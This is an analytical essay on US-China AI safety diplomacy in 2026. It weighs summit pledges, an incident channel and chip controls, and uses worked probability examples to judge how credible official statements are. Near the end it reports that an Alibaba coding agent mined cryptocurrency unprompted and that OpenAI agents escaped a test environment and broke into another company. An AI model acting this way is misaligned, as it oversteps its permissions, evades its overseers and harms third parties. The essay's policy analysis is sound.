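China publicises meetings of this kind. The two countries' militaries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November and safety at sea in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, overlapping with the summit. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the Chinese navy put out a release on the Shanghai talks the day they ended. Suppose an analyst put the chance that AI officials would meet in November at 50%, and the chance that such a meeting would be announced at 80%. If no announcement came, the analyst should lower the estimated chance that they met to about 17%.

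That would still not prove that anyone had broken the September agreement, which promised only an "exchange". The Korea Times took this to mean the meeting between Trump and Xi themselves. Both governments kept their word on 19 November if a few sentences between presidents count, but probably not if the promise required officials to meet and compare how they test models. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, where they could name the people at each end of the incident line, or put Bessent's sentence about military decisions in writing.

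## How to weigh stated openness against strategic interest

Specialists who followed the same speeches, readouts and chip rules in 2026 disagreed about how open Washington and Beijing were to cooperation on AI. Some relied mainly on what the two governments had said, and others on what each stood to gain. To use both, a listener has to decide how much to learn from a statement, depending on whether it serves the speaker's interests.

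### What repetition can show

MIRI offers the most hopeful reading, arguing that China has consistently signalled a willingness to engage on AI governance since at least 2017. Its collection includes statements by Xi, Premier Li Qiang, a vice premier and an ambassador, so the interest is not confined to one official.

Repeating a speech adds little evidence if circumstances stay the same, but China's circumstances have changed. In 2023 Chinese models were well behind American ones, which gave Beijing an obvious reason to want the United States to slow down. According to *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026), several Chinese companies had models nearly as powerful as the best American ones by September 2026. If Chinese officials had talked about danger only to hold America back, their warnings should have faded as the gap closed.

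Instead the warnings became more specific. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. A government that only wanted to impress foreigners would have less reason to alarm the party officials who are *Qiushi*'s main audience.

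There are reasons for caution, though. MIRI set out to collect statements that show a desire to coordinate, so its list can't show how often Chinese officials say the opposite. The list's earliest source, the 2017 plan, also set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The *Qiushi* article appeared three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, in a journal that foreign analysts also read, and it did not call for anyone to slow down. China's old motive also remains, as its computing power is about a seventh of America's, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (The Economist, 2026).

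Evidence of China's conduct is also mixed. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites figures from the research group Concordia AI. These show that Chinese researchers published about 60% more papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026 than in June 2025, but only five of the ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results with any release in the past year.

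Taken together, this is fair evidence that some people near the top of the Chinese system believe AI could escape human control, but much weaker evidence that China would hold back if America did.

### Different fears and shared precautions

In the Foreign Policy column *Why Trump and Xi Won't Cooperate on AI Safety*, Palmer (2026) thinks the United States and China mean different things by AI risk. He says America's technology elite worries about superintelligence, while Chinese bureaucrats worry about technical failures and about political and economic disruption. People who want to control a superintelligence will ask for different rules than people who want to protect young people's jobs. Chan adds that Chinese companies expect runaway self-improvement to be a long way off because they have less computing power. They therefore see little reason to slow down for it.

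Two governments can want the same precaution for different reasons. If an AI agent broke into a hospital network, an official who feared superintelligence and an official who feared public unrest would both want to hear about it quickly. Chinese views also vary. The Economist reports that Xue Lan, who heads a state expert committee on AI, said models should not keep improving themselves without human involvement.

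Palmer's other argument is harder to answer. Chinese leaders can change regulations largely as they please, but an American president has to deal with Congress, the courts and company lobbyists. If a court struck down an American safety rule, Beijing might conclude that Washington had lied. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June shows that an administration can sometimes act without Congress, but in that case it used export controls, which are a poor basis for a lasting promise about safety.

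Comparing Chinese and American domestic documents helps to locate the common ground. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, studied 30 Chinese and 14 American texts from governments, companies and other bodies. They left out international declarations to see what each country told its own people. Two researchers independently judged how far the texts agreed on each subject, then settled their differences by discussion.

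| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems; users knowing too little about them | Using AI to improve safety; consulting a range of groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, lack of robustness, models that nobody can explain | Testing models, outside audits, licensing, watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure rules, liability |

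The strongest agreement is on things any government would want. A state planning to win an AI race also needs reliable systems, so agreement about reliability is weak evidence of restraint. But such agreement does suggest subjects officials could work on together without first settling whether they trust each other.

Siddiqui and colleagues found only some Chinese concern about AI evading human control, compared with much wider discussion in the United States. They also noted that one 2024 draft of a Chinese standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft did not. They collected the texts in April 2024, and much of the American material came from the Biden executive order that Trump later revoked. Since then, loss of control has appeared in a Chinese government document, TC260's 2026 framework, while the White House has become less willing to talk about safety. The two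 countries' stated concerns may overlap as much as they did then, but in different areas.

### Cooperation without trust

In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026, also in *Foreign Policy*) argues that the two governments can cooperate without trust or consensus. He wants them to start with narrow agreements on preventing extreme risks, managing crises and developing ways to verify promises. For example, technical officials could compare how they test models without revealing how the models work or how to defeat their safeguards. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), where Singer works, published a related argument that parallel safety work matters more than agreeing to do the same things.

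Each country benefits from taking these steps anyway, which makes them attractive but also poor evidence of good intentions. Singer hopes that small agreements will build trust for larger ones, but a government that meant to race would also like to learn how its rival tests models. The meetings could produce better tools for checking later promises, which would help even if neither side had come to trust the other.

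In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), who has led international work against money laundering, proposes that governments agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. When the signs appeared, developers would have to slow or pause specified work. Governments would not need to trust each other if cheating were easy enough to detect and its consequences serious enough to deter it.

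David Sacks, one of Trump's top AI advisers, thinks that condition cannot be met. The Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying, "we don't have trust and we can't verify." This is a serious objection to Wagman's plan for a pause, because the share of research done by AI is recorded inside companies and a government could hide it. It is a much weaker objection to Singer's technical meetings, because America would lose little if China attended in bad faith.

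Lonergan, writing in War on the Rocks, would judge the new dialogue and incident channel only as confidence-building measures. By that standard, they succeed if they make accidental conflict less likely, even if neither country restrains its AI. Washington and Moscow found their hotline worth having even though they distrusted each other. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference.

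The precedent with China is less encouraging. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a hotline with Washington in August 2022, after then House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have made little use of it. Sam Bresnick of CSET, writing in War on the Rocks' *Triumph or Procrastination?*, expects the AI channel to have similar trouble because China struggles to share information in a crisis. If China suspended the AI channel during a dispute over Taiwan, American officials would learn that China was angry about Taiwan but almost nothing about Chinese AI.

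Lonergan suggests that departures from agreed behaviour could still provide early warning, but that depends on when they happen. Russia stopped sharing military information under the Vienna Document, a European agreement, in 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and too late to warn of it. Lonergan also concedes that negotiating such agreements can become an end in itself.

### Safety talks and chip controls

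American offers to talk look different when seen from Beijing. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes an American government that says it wants to discuss shared dangers while it expands sanctions and export controls against China's AI industry. A government that wanted to keep China permanently behind would do the same, since it would lose little by talking and might even gain a respectable reason for further controls. Bresnick reports that China suspects American safety rhetoric of serving this purpose.

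The best American answer is that a government that sincerely feared both dangerous AI and Chinese power would also offer talks and restrict chips. Chinese officials could learn more if Washington limited its own companies in some way that did nothing to weaken China.

Xiao asks both governments to align their policies with their stated aims, and suggests that they avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. She does not require an end to chip controls before talks. In November, Washington tightened chip limits three days before the Shenzhen meeting. She also criticises Beijing, which has called for substantive technical engagement but has never publicly set out an agenda.

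The United States could offer China chips in exchange for safety commitments. In a May commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Singer argued that Washington should reject such a deal, as it had in 2024. One problem is that China could at any time stop honouring a commitment to test its models, and America could not easily recover the chips it had delivered. The chips on offer may also be worth less to Beijing than Americans assume. According to Reuters, Bessent told CNBC that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip they could buy with a licence.

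The Economist quotes an adviser to China's government as saying that Beijing may no longer need to link AI talks to chip supplies, because Chinese labs have released so many impressive models. If that is right, China's willingness to talk has become more informative, because a government using safety to get chips would refuse to talk until it got them. China did raise AI safety in Shenzhen despite the new limits, but only in one sentence, so there is little evidence so far.

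### When interest makes a statement believable

Much of this debate relies on a rule of thumb. Listeners can believe a statement that suits the speaker's interest, but they learn little from it. They learn more from a statement that goes against that interest, but should suspect a trick.

An example with invented numbers shows what the rule gets right. An American analyst is 90% sure that China wants to avoid an accidental war caused by AI. China then says that it does. Of governments that want to avoid such a war, 99% would say so, but so would 90% of those that don't care, so the analyst's confidence rises only to 91%. The same analyst sees only a 10% chance that China would halt its largest training runs if America did. China then offers to do this. Half of sincere governments would make that offer, but only a tenth of insincere ones would, so the analyst's confidence rises to 36%. The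 offer was far more informative than the remark about war, but the analyst should still think that China probably wouldn't halt its runs.

The remark about war was believable because of what the analyst already knew about Chinese interests. A listener can learn more from a statement that suits the speaker when the speaker's interests are uncertain. Foreigners can't work out how much Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI by counting China's chips, so they may learn something new from a warning to party officials in *Qiushi*.

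Statements that suit both sides can also be useful without revealing anything about sincerity. If two governments want to avoid an accidental war, neither gains by giving the other a false telephone number for its duty officer, so each can believe the number it receives, which it could not have guessed. Much of the information missing from the incident channel is of this kind.

The advice about statements against interest is more misleading, because people easily confuse saying something with doing it. A government that wanted to lead in AI would hurt itself by halting its training runs, but it could promise to halt them without giving anything up.

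Such offers would also become less informative if listeners began to reward them. If the rewards led 40% of insincere governments to make the offer, instead of 10%, an offer would raise the analyst's confidence from 10% to only 12%.

A statement is more credible when being believed would hurt the speaker. The Economist mentions that Alibaba revealed in 2025 that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without being told to, and that OpenAI disclosed that thousands of its agents had escaped from a testing environment. Companies do not usually want customers to believe such things. But OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, which might have exposed the incident anyway, and a story about dangerous agents also makes them look capable. A government that admitted to a damaging accident would show that it was honest about accidents, but not that it was willing to stop.

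### Five questions for a statement

A reader can use these points by asking five questions about any official statement. The table applies them to Xi's July speech, the incident channel and the oral pledge on military decisions.

| Question | Xi's July speech | Incident channel | Oral military pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would an insincere government say it too? | Almost certainly | Yes, because it also fears an accidental war | Yes, at least in the narrowest version |
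| Does the speaker gain if others believe it? | Yes, in goodwill, customers and influence over global rules | Sometimes, because a false message could buy time in a crisis | Yes, if the rival then keeps slower human checks |
| What does breaking it cost? | Nothing, because it promises nothing specific | The other side's reports, and some credibility | Little, because either side can dispute the terms |
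| Could anyone see a breach? | No | Sometimes, if a victim traces an incident that nobody reported | Hardly ever |
| Whom does it bind, and for how long? | Nobody | Both governments, until one stops answering | Perhaps Trump and Xi, while they hold office |

An insincere government would make all three statements too, so none of them is much evidence of whether China or America would hold back in a race. The questions about cost, breach and duration are still useful because they show whether a rival could rely on a statement even if the government behind it had bad intentions. Only the incident channel does reasonably well on these questions, and only if the two sides first agree what counts as an incident.

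Xi's speech could become more informative later, depending on how Chinese officials use it. Those who want stricter rules can now quote him when they argue with ministries or companies. If a binding rule followed and delayed a powerful Chinese model because the model might escape control, the speech would have had a real effect. Foreign analysts should still give most of the weight to the rule, because they could have learned about China's priorities from it without the speech.

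Americans heard about the military pledge from Bessent, so they have to ask first whether Xi agreed to it and then whether he would keep it. Chinese officials know what Xi said, but they have to ask whether the US will keep Trump's promises after his term ends in January 2029. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that shifting politics in Washington were already putting pressure on the truce between the two countries. Xi faces no term limit, but he could change his mind.

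### The cost of dismissing a sincere offer

All of this encourages suspicion, which can also lead governments to reject sincere offers. A government that trusts a false promise will often find out in the end, but one that rejects a sincere offer may never learn of its mistake, because the offer lapses and nobody sees what would have followed. Officials are therefore likely to hear about more cases of misplaced trust than of misplaced doubt.

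Sacks may have made this mistake in September, when he said that China had "already rejected" a slower pace of development. Chinese state media had attacked Amodei's plan, but the Foreign Ministry had neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown. Washington could have asked for an answer. After the September summit, Prescott (2026) warned in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that people might remember it as a "fatal blunder" in which both governments and the AI industry chose ceremony over action.

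How much confidence a listener needs depends on the price of each mistake:

confidence needed = cost of wrongly believing ÷ (cost of wrongly believing + cost of wrongly dismissing)

If a government would lose 90 points by believing a false promise to pause and 30 by dismissing a true one, it should accept only if it is more than 75% confident that the promise is sincere. For the incident channel, it might lose 1 point by joining with a dishonest partner and 10 by turning down an honest one, so about 9% confidence would be enough. A government that put the chance of sincerity at 30% should therefore join the channel and refuse the pause. Demanding the same level of trust for both would be inconsistent with these estimates.

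The calculation also shows how two people can disagree about a pause while agreeing about China. If someone thinks a missed chance to slow down could lead to a catastrophic loss of 900 points instead of 30, the confidence needed for a pause also falls to 9%. Part of the disagreement between Prescott and Sacks may be about how dangerous the technology is, rather than about Xi.

A government can use a small conditional step to test a large offer that is valuable but too risky to accept outright. For example, an agreement might gain the government 20 points if its partner is sincere and lose it 20 if not. If the government is 30% confident that the partner is sincere, accepting at once would lose it 8 points on average. It could instead give up 1 point to take a small first step, then go ahead only if the partner matched it. If 80% of sincere partners and 10% of insincere ones would match the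 step, a match would raise the government's confidence to 77%, and the plan would gain it 2.4 points on average.

The government should choose a step that an insincere partner would dislike matching. If 70% of insincere partners matched it because they were waiting for a bigger prize, a matching response would raise confidence only to 33%, and the government would have wasted what it gave up. A friendly meeting is a poor test because an insincere partner would readily agree to one.

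Whom each side sends to a meeting is a slightly better sign of whether it wants results. Singer writes that at Geneva in 2024 America sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy officials who wanted relief from export controls. Seth Center, who led the American team, told The Economist that China's "scripted" diplomacy does not suit a subject as fluid as AI. If Beijing sent engineers with authority to negotiate, that would be a modest sign that it wanted results. Sending diplomats again would be a weaker sign that it did not, since Xiao points out that in both countries much of the expertise is in companies and universities while the authority is in government. Chinese officials could also ask whether an American delegation led by the Treasury secretary wanted results.

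The military pledge would be even easier to test. Washington could write one sentence about human involvement in military decisions and propose that both governments publish it on the same day. If Xi had agreed to the pledge, China would lose little by publishing it, and it accepted a similar sentence about nuclear weapons in 2024. If China refused, American officials would have reason to doubt Bessent's account. Before making the offer, they would have to choose among his three versions of the pledge, and their own armed forces might object to the broadest.
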